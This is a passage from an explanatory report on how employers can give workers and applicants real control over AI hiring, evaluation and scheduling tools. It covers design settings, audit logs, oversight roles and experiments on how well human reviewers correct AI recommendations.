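These arguments revealed trade-offs that separate poll questions would miss. A poll can find majorities for both privacy and accurate evaluation without asking which one people would give up. One employee in the workshops said they would "rather get an unobjective, inaccurate, bad, and unfair evaluation" than have AI track everything at work. Employees also disagreed with their own group's demands. One warned that if the firm revealed that it counted reports, colleagues would write several poor reports instead of one good one.

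Participants also suggested commitments a firm could make in advance. HR staff could add their own scores to the AI's, and the firm could publish how much each counts. HR could also be required to respond when an employee disputes a result. Employees particularly liked such agreements.

Many employees who had wanted exhaustive explanations changed their minds during the sessions, after the experts warned that the correlations AI finds may not be causes. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel Prizes, but the chocolate doesn't cause the wins. An employee who acted on an AI's explanation of a bad score might change something that hadn't caused it. Park and colleagues see the employees' change of mind as a sign that they learned as they debated.

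Some employees may instead have deferred to people who knew more about the technology, and 12 of the 24 wondered whether they could understand an AI's statistical results. The HR managers' objection also differed from the experts'. One HR manager feared that a "smart worker" would find the AI's weak points and use them to resist the evaluation. But an employee may want an explanation precisely to find mistakes. If the firm's experts decide which explanations staff may see, the employer controls the evidence an employee could use in an appeal.

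The workshops are good evidence of what these groups disagree about, but weaker evidence that the proposed solutions would last. Park and colleagues point out that participants may have been more flexible because the scenarios were hypothetical. For example, an HR manager can easily agree to an outside audit of a system her firm doesn't own.

### People who are missing or afraid to speak

Rejected applicants are easy to miss because the employer has no further contact with them. Others drop out before anyone can ask them, as most did in the *Better Together* experiment, so a feedback form at the end of the interview would miss them. Park and colleagues studied performance evaluation, so they did not recruit applicants. But an employer that held similar workshops with current staff to design a hiring system would hear only from people the old system had accepted.

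Agency workers are employed by an agency, but a client's software may set their shifts, so neither firm's staff survey necessarily covers the system that manages them. Gig workers may have no workplace where anyone could hold a meeting. Park and colleagues had no separate category for either group. The people left out often include those whom a system has treated worst, so consulting current staff probably understates how much people want a right of appeal.

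Other workers take part in studies but hold back what they think. Several participants in Park and colleagues' study asked for individual sessions because they did not want to discuss their firm's system in front of people from other companies, and some did not want to be in a group with people from their own. The researchers left out company names and paraphrased remarks that might look like whistle-blowing. In Resume Now's 2025 survey, according to HRO Today, 57% of workers feared retaliation for asking the wrong question. The sample is too odd to trust the percentage, but the fear is plausible.

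Separate sessions make it safer to speak, but participants then can't question each other directly. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes workshops that instead put managers and workers in the same room to discuss AI agents that stand in for managers. Participants spoke in fixed turns, in rotating order, and the researchers encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas. These rules keep managers from taking up all the time, but a manager could still remember a worker's remark at the next performance review. The format therefore suits people from different firms better than a manager and her own staff.

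What people reveal also depends on who runs the session. The Amazon workers who told Cheon and Erickson about their tricks probably would not have demonstrated them at a workshop organised by Amazon.

### Participation after the decision

An employer can sign a contract for a system, invite staff to a workshop on how its dashboard should look, and then announce that employees helped design it. Critics of participation object that such a workshop only makes a decision already made look legitimate. Staff have no influence over whether the system is used or what it measures, and they may later find it harder to complain.

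Park and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. Many employees came to see AI evaluation more positively after other participants explained the risks of transparency and of faulty explanations. An employer that had already bought a system could use the same kind of discussion to reduce resistance without changing the software. Informed consent doesn't solve this if workers can be penalized for refusing. Park and colleagues cite reports that Amazon delivery drivers could lose their jobs if they did not consent to AI cameras.

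Participants' satisfaction is a poor test of whether they had influence. People can value a chance to speak even when it comes too late to change anything, so a token workshop could get excellent feedback.

Late workshops can still be useful, because the employer may be able to change settings, such as the time a schedule allows for breaks. But it can't easily cancel a contract it has just signed.

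There is little evidence from HR on when workshops change a design. Park and colleagues' workshops were not tied to any firm's system, and many employers and HR managers who took part wanted to see real cases. Park and colleagues cite two examples from other fields, which suggest that it matters when people are involved and whether the designers can act on their objections. In San Francisco, researchers found that an algorithm for assigning pupils to schools had failed, and that its design had not reflected the views of parents or of the school district's policy designers. This supports involving people early, while the purpose and criteria are still open. In work on algorithms for online communities, Zhu and colleagues had the power to drop design options, and they removed those that some of the people affected strongly opposed.

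Park and colleagues chose not to copy that rule because they thought interests in HR conflict so much that removing every disputed option might be impossible. If employees could veto monitoring and employers could veto transparency, little might be left to build. A workshop inside a firm therefore needs another way to settle disagreements, and participants need to know beforehand who will decide and whether rejecting the system is still possible. The employer could also publish each proposal with its response, so staff can compare what they asked for with what the software does.

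## How are these preferences built into the software?

A developer cannot program "a human must decide" until someone specifies which decisions the human makes, what they see before deciding and what happens if they do nothing. In a CV screener, the answers become settings, such as one that keeps a rejection pending until a recruiter confirms it. In a shift scheduler, employees' wishes become numbers and rules in a calculation, because giving one person Saturday off often means someone else has to work. Researchers have used prototypes and examples to work out how both could work, but these are weak evidence of what the software employers use does.

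### Turning "a human must decide" into settings

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to list 488 questions that makers of recruitment software should be able to answer. The questions are grouped under 94 requirements from the EU's AI Act. They concern a system that extracts details such as education and work history from each CV, converts the text into lists of numbers and scores how closely each applicant matches the job description. The system then ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist, and HR staff make the final decision.

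In that design, a person might see only the end of the process. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask whether a human checks each critical step or only the last one, and whether recruiters can correct extraction errors as well as change the ranking. Suppose the software reads a current job as one that ended in 2019, and the applicant's score drops. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist has no reason to check the date, but one who also sees the extracted details can fix it and have the software score the CV again.

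A screener could turn the forms of control that applicants and recruiters want into settings like these:

| Wish | Possible setting | What the employer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides | A rejection stays pending until a recruiter confirms it | Whether recruiters can confirm 100 rejections with one click |
| The human forms their own view | The CV opens first, and the score appears once the recruiter has entered a judgement | Whether the recruiter can then change that judgement |
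| Override | The recruiter can change a score or add someone to the shortlist | Whether this needs a reason or a manager's approval |
| Appeal | A rejected applicant can reopen the application | Whether a different person reviews it, and whether the job stays open |
| Opt-out | The application skips the scoring and goes to a recruiter | Whether the recruiter can see that the applicant opted out |

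The employer also has to decide what happens if no recruiter acts on a pending rejection. If it becomes final after 14 days, the AI decides whenever recruiters are too busy to review it. If the application moves forward instead, recruiters have a reason to look at it, but a backlog could fill the interview schedule with unsuitable applicants.

Software can also reveal information gradually, or show several possible outputs instead of one. Punzi and colleagues mention both as ways to make reviewers less likely to accept a score automatically. They also ask how the software tells recruiters that two scores are too close to separate. A ranked list might still place those two applicants 30th and 31st, so a recruiter who stops at 30 would reject one of them over a meaningless difference. Punzi and colleagues did not test whether these designs help reviewers catch mistakes.

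### What it costs to read the rejections

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 600 fall below the screener's cut-off. At three minutes each, reading all 600 applications takes 30 hours, while reading a random 10% takes 3 hours and leaves 540 unread.

Suppose also that 30 of the 600 are qualified and, optimistically, that the recruiter recognises every qualified applicant whose application she reads. If she reads all 600, she finds all 30. If she reads only the sample, she finds 3 on average, and there is about a 4% chance that she finds none.

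The sample can still help people whose applications nobody read, if the employer uses it to correct the screener. If the three wrongly rejected applicants all failed because of a rule against engineers with a Bachelor of Arts, someone can change the rule and score all 600 again. If they have nothing in common, the employer has learned only that roughly 5% of the rejections are wrong, and with 3 errors in 60, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

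The recruiter could instead spend her 3 hours on the 60 applicants closest to the cut-off. If the scores are roughly right, she would probably find a larger number of qualified people, but she would miss an engineer a faulty rule had put at the bottom. Reading those 60 applications and a random 60 of the others would take 6 hours and leave 480 unread.

One of the Graz representatives proposed this kind of sampling, and it seems a sensible compromise for an employer that can't spare 30 hours. But it doesn't give applicants the human decision that most of them want. Although people check the screener, the employer can't truthfully tell every rejected applicant that a person read their application.

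### What the log needs to contain

Without a record of what recruiters did, an employer can't tell whether any of these settings works. Punzi and colleagues ask how the software logs overrides, whether the records include applicants' appeals, and whether anyone could alter an entry unnoticed. They also ask whether the software logs every borderline case, such as an applicant just below the cut-off, or only unusual patterns across many applicants.

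If the software rejects an applicant who scores 58 when the cut-off is 60, a useful entry in the record would contain both numbers, the model version, the time the recruiter opened the CV, her decision and her reason. If she overrides the rejection, the original score should stay in the record. If she confirms it and the applicant appeals, the entry for the appeal should link to the earlier decision and name the second reviewer.

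The employer could then count how many rejections recruiters confirmed without opening the CV, and how many appeals succeeded. If the log contains only "rejected", the employer can't tell whether a recruiter reviewed the application carefully or just clicked to confirm.

But this log also monitors the recruiters. An employer could use the same timestamps to set them a quota, which would push them to confirm rejections faster. Someone also has to read the log, as the Graz representatives pointed out about complete records. It is probably better to pick a few figures, such as the share of CVs that recruiters opened, and make a named person responsible for checking them.

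### Explaining a score from another company's model

Punzi and colleagues focus on recruitment software that uses another company's large language model. That company may keep the model's workings secret, so the developer of the recruitment software may be unable to find out why an applicant scored, say, 58. Under the AI Act, regulators receive more technical detail about such models than the developers who build on them do.

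The developer can have the model write a reason for each score, but Punzi and colleagues warn that these explanations may be unreliable. For example, a fluent paragraph about limited leadership experience may have little to do with how the model arrived at a score of 58. A recruiter who reads it might feel better informed without being any more able to spot a mistake.

An ablation test provides better evidence. It removes one item from the CV and measures how much the score changes, which works even when the developer can't look inside the model. If deleting a career break raises the score from 58 to 66, the recruiter knows that the break kept this applicant below the cut-off. She can then decide whether it should have. The test doesn't show whether career breaks predict poor performance.

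Appeals are also harder if the supplier updates the model, because the same CV may get a different score a month later. The reviewer needs to know which version produced the original score and, ideally, to have access to that version.

### Dividing oversight between several people

A recruiter who reviews one application at a time may not notice that an AI screening tool is treating a whole group badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, proposes a framework and a template for documenting who should notice what. For each person with an oversight role, the template covers what they monitor, how they assess risks, how they make decisions and what actions they can take.

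In one hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. The software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each new applicant's fit from 0% to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores.

| Who oversees the system | What they monitor | What they can do |
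|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Audio quality, transcription errors, and accents or dialects that might affect one applicant's score | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Technical benchmarks, and changes in scores across groups over time | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Whether the problems that others report are fairness problems | Warn the others, stop the scoring and suggest a solution |

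Suppose an applicant with a poor microphone scores 35%. The hiring manager sees a warning about the audio, so she ignores the score and watches the video. If many applicants with the same accent score badly despite good microphones, she may notice nothing unusual in any single case, but the technician can see the pattern and stop the scoring.

When filling in the template, Gaube and colleagues found that two of the people with oversight roles might each leave a problem to the other. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

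The example has other gaps. Everyone decides for themselves when to intervene, so no level of transcription error obliges the manager to watch the video. She is also responsible for filling the job quickly, which gives her a reason to skip it. The warning tool tracks the share of words the software gets wrong, but measuring that normally requires a correct transcript, so for a new applicant it could only be an estimate. The manager writes to rejected applicants, but the example includes no way for them to appeal.

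### How a wish enters the rota

Scheduling software searches for a rota that obeys certain rules and does as well as possible on some measure. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) note in *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* that existing systems mostly optimise for efficiency, within rules on matters such as rest breaks and minimum staffing.

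Suppose Ana can't work on Tuesday evenings because she looks after her father. The program could treat this as a constraint and never give her a Tuesday evening shift. This protects her fully, but if enough colleagues add constraints, no rota will satisfy them all.

The program could also give Ana's wish a weight. If a Tuesday shift for her adds 5 penalty points and each hour of overtime for someone else adds 2, the program will schedule two hours of overtime to keep her evening free, but not three. Her preference is on file either way, and she may not know that her employer has assigned it a weight.

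The program also needs a fairness rule for comparing one person's wishes with another's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have to work one of three shifts, and rate them from 0 to 10:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Chloe | 5 | 9 | 5 |

There are six possible rotas. Three of them have both a lower total and a lower minimum than Rota B, which leaves these:

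| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota A | Morning (10) | Night (1) | Afternoon (9) | 20 | 1 |
| Rota B | Morning (10) | Afternoon (4) | Night (5) | 19 | 4 |
| Rota C | Afternoon (6) | Morning (7) | Night (5) | 18 | 5 |

A program that maximises total satisfaction picks Rota A and puts Ben on nights. One that protects the worst-off worker picks Rota C, where nobody's rating is below 5. The employer can combine the two aims by multiplying the lowest rating by a weight and adding the result to the total. With a weight of 0.5, Rota B scores highest, with 21 points against 20.5 for each of the others. With a weight above 1, Rota C scores highest.

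Someone has to choose the weight, because no calculation can determine the right one. If the ratings stay the same and the program maximises the total from scratch every week, Ben will work every night shift. Employees could reasonably care more about the weight than about whether a manager signs the finished rota.

Workers can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If Ben raises his rating for the morning from 7 to 10, two rotas tie for the highest total, and he has the morning shift in both. People who report honestly, or rarely use the top of the scale, lose out to those who give higher ratings.

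### Turning workers' answers into a model

A rating out of ten is a crude way to describe what someone wants from a schedule. Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, tried instead to estimate workers' preferences from their choices. They first interviewed nine shift workers and two managers to find out what mattered. Then 25 other shift workers used a web tool to build models of their own preferences.

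Each worker first rated the importance of schedule features such as total hours, working only on weekdays, and having the same days every week. They then chose between pairs of schedules, 28 times on average. A separate exercise was meant to capture what they considered fair. In it, they chose which of two workers should get a shift, 34 times on average, based on features such as reliability, seniority and having received fewer hours than requested.

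The tool used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained each worker's choices. Suppose one worker's weights, invented here for illustration, are 1.5 for having only weekday shifts, 0.4 for having the same days every week, and 0.3 for five extra hours. Schedule A has only weekday shifts, so it scores 1.5. Schedule B includes weekends but has fixed days and five more hours, so it scores 0.7. The formula 1/(1 + e^−0.8) converts the difference of 0.8 into a predicted 69% chance that she will choose Schedule A.

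Workers then saw the estimated weights beside the importance ratings they had given at the start, along with a list of schedules ranked by the model. They chose whether the weights or the ratings represented them better. Of the 25 workers, 15 chose the estimated weights for schedules and 21 chose them for fairness.

The fairness models predicted workers' choices with an average accuracy of 84%. The schedule models were only 56% accurate, when guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Lee and colleagues think schedule preferences were more complex than their method could capture. The workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure, so their approval is not good evidence that a model is ready to assign shifts.

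Workers also wanted very different schedules. Nearly every feature of a schedule was the most important one to somebody, and some people would give up hours to get better days. Of 18 people who worked as cashiers, six said cashiering was their favorite task and five said it was their least favorite. Workers agreed more about fairness, and most gave priority to reliable and high-performing colleagues, then to those in need.

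This complicates the choice between Rota A and Rota C, because many of these workers would apparently want to know whether Ben turns up on time before deciding if he deserves the morning shift. The three scheduling managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had a different idea of fairness. All three leaned towards meeting everyone's preferences equally rather than maximising total satisfaction, and they suggested rotating whose preferences come first. The managers were answering a different question from the workers, but someone still has to decide how to combine the two ideas before a program can follow both.

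The exercise changed what some workers thought they wanted. One first said that total hours mattered most to her, but later accepted her model's ranking of them as her second least important feature. She planned to tell her manager what she had learned. That is a benefit even if no program ever uses her model, but it also means that her first answers would have been a poor basis for scheduling her shifts.

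Preferences can change again when someone has a child or goes back to college. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) asks how often an employer would need to repeat the questions to avoid what Delgado and colleagues call "fossilised preference models", which rely on outdated data. It also asks whether all preferences can or should become numbers, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants wanted a person to review and approve the schedule, which partly answers the question of accountability.

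### Nine months of self-scheduling

In a German retirement community, Uhde and colleagues instead gave workers information about each other's wishes and left them to settle conflicts in person. Team leaders there collected requests for days off in a paper notebook and drafted the rota, which a central planner then checked. In February 2019, one team of about 15 people began using an app on a shared tablet alongside this system.

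Workers could ask for a free morning, afternoon or whole day, at first three times a month and later five. The app had no field for giving a reason, because the researchers wanted people to explain in person if they needed to. Everyone could see when colleagues had asked for time off. If the requests left too few staff, the app would notify only the people involved and show them who could withdraw a request to solve the problem.

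Workers had less control than "self-scheduling" suggests. The team leader still completed the rota, and the central planner could change it for legal reasons. The retirement community set the weekends in advance and decided when to publish the schedule. Many workers cared a great deal about the publication date because they waited for the schedule before making even important private appointments.

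By early November, 11 team members had made 105 requests, 62 of them for whole days. One person made 26, more than ten of her colleagues combined, and five people made none. The total is somewhat inflated because 31 of the requests were for November, when a new team leader sat down with some workers and had them enter their wishes through the planner's screen.

Workers who made few requests sometimes still had preferences about their shifts. One saw her partner only every second weekend but made a single request in nine months. She didn't expect colleagues to object to a request for something like a trip to the Christmas market, but said she was "too proud" to make one. Another worked on her birthday because she didn't dare ask for the day off, after which the team leader started a birthday calendar. Others didn't plan far enough ahead to make requests. A program that maximised the number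 of requests it granted would treat all these people as content with any shift.

Nobody used the app's function for resolving conflicts. Workers, who said at first that there had been no conflicts, were preventing them. They checked the calendar and moved private appointments to days when nobody else had asked for time off, or borrowed staff from another team. At Christmas they followed a rule that anyone who had Christmas off worked at New Year. When the New Year's shift had more people than it needed, an efficient program would have sent the extra person home, but one worker insisted on keeping to the rule because it would have been unfair for someone to get both holidays off.

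Only one conflict went to senior management. More nurses wanted to join a staff trip to the Oktoberfest than could be spared, so the general manager drew lots between the last two.

The central planner caused more resentment. He once changed a shift without knowing the team leader had asked for that time off, and she told him to ask first next time. Software could prevent this by marking granted requests and requiring the planner to contact the employee before changing one.

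The study's results are encouraging for cooperative teams that share a calendar. But Uhde and colleagues chose this team partly because it got on well, and they did not measure whether the app improved workers' well-being or saved planners time. If team members distrusted each other, a worker too proud to ask might do even worse, and the team might need formal rules to settle conflicts.

### Evidence from software in use

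Uhde and colleagues' app, a research prototype, is the only one of these designs that a team used to plan real shifts. Lee and colleagues' tool never produced a live rota. Gaube and colleagues' hiring case is an illustration, and Punzi and colleagues describe an abstract system. *The Algorithm and the Crowd* reports that workers were highly satisfied with a scheduling system that uses their preferences and feedback and shows them how it works, but that system is also a prototype. None of these works examines how a commercial product behaves once an employer has configured it.

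Employers use some controls of this kind, such as the choice of interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment and Amazon managers' power to excuse time off task. But these examples don't show how the software presents a score to a reviewer or how often reviewers change that score.

A vendor's manual could show that a product has a confirmation step or an appeal button, but evidence of real control would have to include the employer's settings and logs, which show whether these features are switched on and used. The retirement community's app had a conflict function, which the researchers explained to the team in a workshop, but nobody had used it nine months later.

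An employer or works council could test a product before buying it by having the vendor trace one rejected application from start to finish. The vendor should be able to show what the software extracted from the CV, which version of the model scored it, what the recruiter saw and when, and what would happen if the applicant appealed. For scheduling software, the vendor could trace one refused request and show which rule or weight outranked it.

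## Does human review deliver the control that people ask for?

Job applicants mostly want a person to decide, and recruiters and managers want to be able to depart from a score. An employer can try to satisfy both by having someone review the software's recommendations. Experiments on this kind of review have had mixed results. In some, people copied a biased system or made its predictions slightly worse. In others, recruiters who worked with AI chose a more balanced or stronger list of candidates than those who worked without it. Much of the difference seems to come from what information people had besides the system's recommendation.

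### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer controls an outcome only if she can change it when the system is wrong. To do that, she needs information from outside the system, because a summary written by the software that produced the score is likely to support that score. She also needs enough time and skill to evaluate that information, and the authority to overrule the score.

Finally, the recruiter needs a reason to disagree. If 95% of a screener's rejections are correct, a recruiter who confirms them all will also be right 95% of the time, with no effort. If her manager counts how many applications she clears, and nobody hears about the good applicants she turned down, disagreeing only slows her down.

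Many systems also make agreement the easiest option. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence in public services. The system shows its assessment first, and an official then confirms or modifies it. The official never has to form her own judgement, and the system's answer may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

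### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, when recruiting staff. The interviews took place between September and December 2025. The great majority felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, and one described herself as "the deciding factor".

However, the recruiters' detailed descriptions of their work showed that AI had often shaped a decision before they made it. One director of recruitment records hiring managers explaining what a job involves. Google's Gemini transcribes the conversation and picks out the themes, and AI then drafts the interview questions and the criteria for scoring candidates. He said his team didn't have to do much to the results. Another recruiter has AI summarise each interview for the hiring manager and said people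 very rarely went back to the transcript.

A manager who reads that summary and picks a candidate makes the final decision, but AI selected what went into the summary and perhaps also the criteria he applies. The transcript would give him independent information only if he opened it.

The director of recruitment had seen a rubric in which the seventh item, added by AI, didn't belong. His team used the rubric without noticing, which led to inappropriate rankings. A recruiter who checked each candidate's score against the rubric would have found nothing wrong with the scores.

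Another recruiter, who uses an AI agent to screen CVs, said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the software followed her instructions. She may well be held responsible for a bad shortlist, but she can't reverse the rejection of a good applicant if she never reviews it.

Many of the recruiters hadn't freely chosen to use these tools. One said her company had set all its departments a goal of using AI to be more productive. Others feared falling behind competitors, or wanted help with the extra applications they receive now that people use AI to apply. A recruiter in this position may have full authority over each candidate but no say in whether AI writes the summaries.

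Applicants' use of AI has also made several recruiters suspicious of CVs that match the job too well, so they rely more on gut instinct and on whether someone would fit the company's culture. Gut instinct is independent of the software, but it can bring back the biases that some recruiters hoped AI would remove. One chief executive had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a colleague already knew her, but changed her mind after the applicant was shortlisted by ChatGPT and did well on a test.

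Surati and colleagues also found signs of deskilling, the loss of skills through disuse, particularly among junior recruiters. One recruiter has AI write screening questions about technologies she doesn't understand, and compared asking them to reading from a prompter. Another, with a year's experience, was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Some recruiters also gained skills. One learned to write a spreadsheet formula by herself after ChatGPT explained why hers didn't work. The losses matter more for human review, though, because a recruiter who has always worked from AI summaries may not know what a good summary leaves out.

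All this comes from recruiters' own accounts. Surati and colleagues didn't test anyone's skills or compare hires made using AI's criteria with those a recruiter's criteria would have produced. Only 19 of the 560 people they contacted through LinkedIn took part, and they looked only for people who used generative AI, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. A rubric written by AI might be better than the one a busy recruiter would have written. Researchers have to vary a recommendation to measure how much it changes decisions.

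### Copying a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people complete 1,526 hiring tasks online. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. The tasks covered 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. All the candidates were men, and the researchers used names and memberships of student and community groups to signal whether each was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

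The researchers used a simulated AI to make the recommendations so they could control how biased it was. The moderate version favoured either White candidates or other candidates, about as often as real language models had favoured White candidates when the researchers had them screen CVs. The severe version recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Participants also did one task with no AI and one with an AI that treated both groups equally.

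Without AI, or with the neutral version, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. Whichever group the AI favoured, they chose that group up to 90% of the time, so their own prejudices can't be the main explanation. This automation bias is a serious problem for anyone who expects a reviewer to remove discrimination from a system. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

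The design gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI, however. The researchers had matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so participants who followed the AI picked people about as qualified as those they passed over. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the discrimination appears only across many choices. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers' commentary for Brookings, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify such bias. The experiment supports this for quick choices between similar candidates, but it is weaker evidence on whether a recruiter would follow an AI that preferred someone plainly unqualified.

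The participants weren't HR professionals, as Surati and colleagues point out. Experience might not have helped much, since participants who had hired people before were no better at resisting the AI. Wilson and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory, however.

### Recruiters who could look beyond the list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months to see how each way of working affected the balance between women and men.

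The ratio is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter, and 0.8 means women were 20% less likely to.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all) | 0.699 |
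| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – people they picked from the list | 0.791 |
| – people they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who reviewed the AI's list made it more balanced, but their picks from it were still less balanced than the people other recruiters found without AI. The combined result was the best of the three because the recruiters reviewing the list could also add people the AI had left out. Reviewers who can only approve or reject names on a list can't do this.

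Kaya and Bogers can't explain why recruiters searched in a more balanced way after seeing the AI's list, but the type of vacancy may be part of the reason. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The AI's top recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which suggests that the two sets of vacancies differed from the start. The paper also reports a significant advantage of 0.063 for the combined method over recruiters alone, but the averages differ by only 0.041. The larger number matches the gap between 0.813 and 0.876.

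Recruiters worked without candidates' names or photos, which may have made their choices fairer than at other firms. The ratio compares all women and men with available CVs, whether or not they suit the job, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean better selection. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. Kaya works for the company, and only he had access to the data.

Kaya and Bogers think recruiters' choices became fairer as they gave candidates more thought. The candidates whom recruiters contacted were more balanced than those whose CVs they opened, and these were more balanced than those they only saw in a list of results. Kaya and Bogers also suspect that heavy workloads explain why the ratio varied so much from month to month, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods.

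### Recruiters who learned something new from AI

In the Danish study, the AI and the recruiters worked from the same CVs. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Better Together*) examines an AI that interviews applicants, which gives recruiters information that isn't in the CV. It reports two field experiments with real vacancies at micro1, an online recruitment platform.

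In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw the CV and a score for how well it matched the job. The other also saw the AI's interview report, with ratings for each skill. Both groups drew up shortlists, and hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group had chosen them or what the AI had concluded.

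Hiring managers passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the AI's report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, counting people who missed the interview as failures. With only 140 finalists, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from the group whose process included an AI interview and 35 from the group whose process didn't. By the same count, 19 of the 35 passed in the AI interview group and 12 of the 35 in the other. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence by itself. It became clearer when the researchers adjusted for differences between the candidates.

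The AI's report seems to have helped because CVs were unreliable. In the second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An outside developer reviewed 60 of the interview transcripts and agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings. Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger interview ratings.

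These experiments are good evidence that AI can help recruiters, but they don't show that recruiters controlled the AI. Each report linked to the video and transcript, which recruiters typically didn't open. In the second experiment, recruiters could shortlist any of the 19,133 people who had not completed the interview, but didn't consider them. Neither experiment included a shortlist drawn up by AI alone, so it's impossible to tell whether the recruiters improved on the AI's ratings or just followed them.

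Nearly all the vacancies were for junior technical jobs, where Aka and colleagues expect AI interviews to help most. They had no data on job performance. Two of them hold positions at micro1 as well as at a university.

### When adjustments make a prediction worse

A reviewer who does intervene may not improve the result. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict students' maths scores, a task taken from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. For each set of five students, they chose estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

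One group had to submit the model's estimate unchanged if they used it, and they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting the other group change the estimate as much as they liked raised that share by 7 percentage points, but it also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The people who could change the estimate were still more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't.

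The reviewers adjusted 63% of the estimates, but they couldn't tell which ones needed it. They changed 64% of the better estimates and only 60% of the worst quarter, and when they did change one of the worst, they moved it by less. They saw the same facts about each student as the model used and never learned how accurate they had been, so they had no way to recognise an estimate that was 30 percentiles out.

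The gain in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments came from more people using a model that outperformed them. Sele and Chugunova removed that benefit by offering a human alternative as accurate as the model, so only the effect of the adjustments remained. An employer whose recruiters already have to use a system is in a similar position, because letting them adjust its scores can't increase the number who use it.

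Most of the participants were students, and they were predicting maths scores rather than hiring. But Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study of hiring by Hoffman and colleagues that found a similar result. Managers who overrode the score from a job test hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected.

### Why the results differ

These studies measured different outcomes. Wilson and colleagues and Kaya and Bogers measured the balance between groups, Aka and colleagues measured who passed an interview, and Sele and Chugunova measured the size of errors. Zhao and Wei decline to pool studies of recruitment AI because an average of such different outcomes would mean little. A reviewer could also improve one outcome while harming another, for example by shortlisting more women but also more people who later fail the interview.

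The reviewers' tasks also differed. In the Swiss experiment, participants had the same facts as the model and could only adjust the number it gave. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants had full CVs, but these gave them no strong reason to prefer anyone. Recruiters at Jobindex could search a whole database for people the AI had missed, which probably best explains their better results, unless the type of vacancy does. At micro1, the AI supplied new information, so the recruiters did better by relying on it.

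The quality of the system also matters. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua describes this as falling asleep at the wheel. If an employer buys a more accurate screening tool, its experienced recruiters may therefore check it less carefully.

### Forty good applicants among 740 rejections

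An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of a review. A screener processes 1,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people. It rejects 740 applicants, including 40 who are qualified, and passes the other 260, including 100 who are unqualified.

Two firms use the same screener on the same applicants. At the first, a recruiter spends three minutes on each rejection, or 37 hours in total, and restores 20 of the 40 qualified applicants. At the second, a recruiter spends 20 seconds on each, or about four hours in total, and restores four. Both recruiters also restore 5% of the unqualified applicants by mistake.

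| | No review | Slow review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants restored | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Unqualified applicants restored by mistake | 0 | 35 | 35 |
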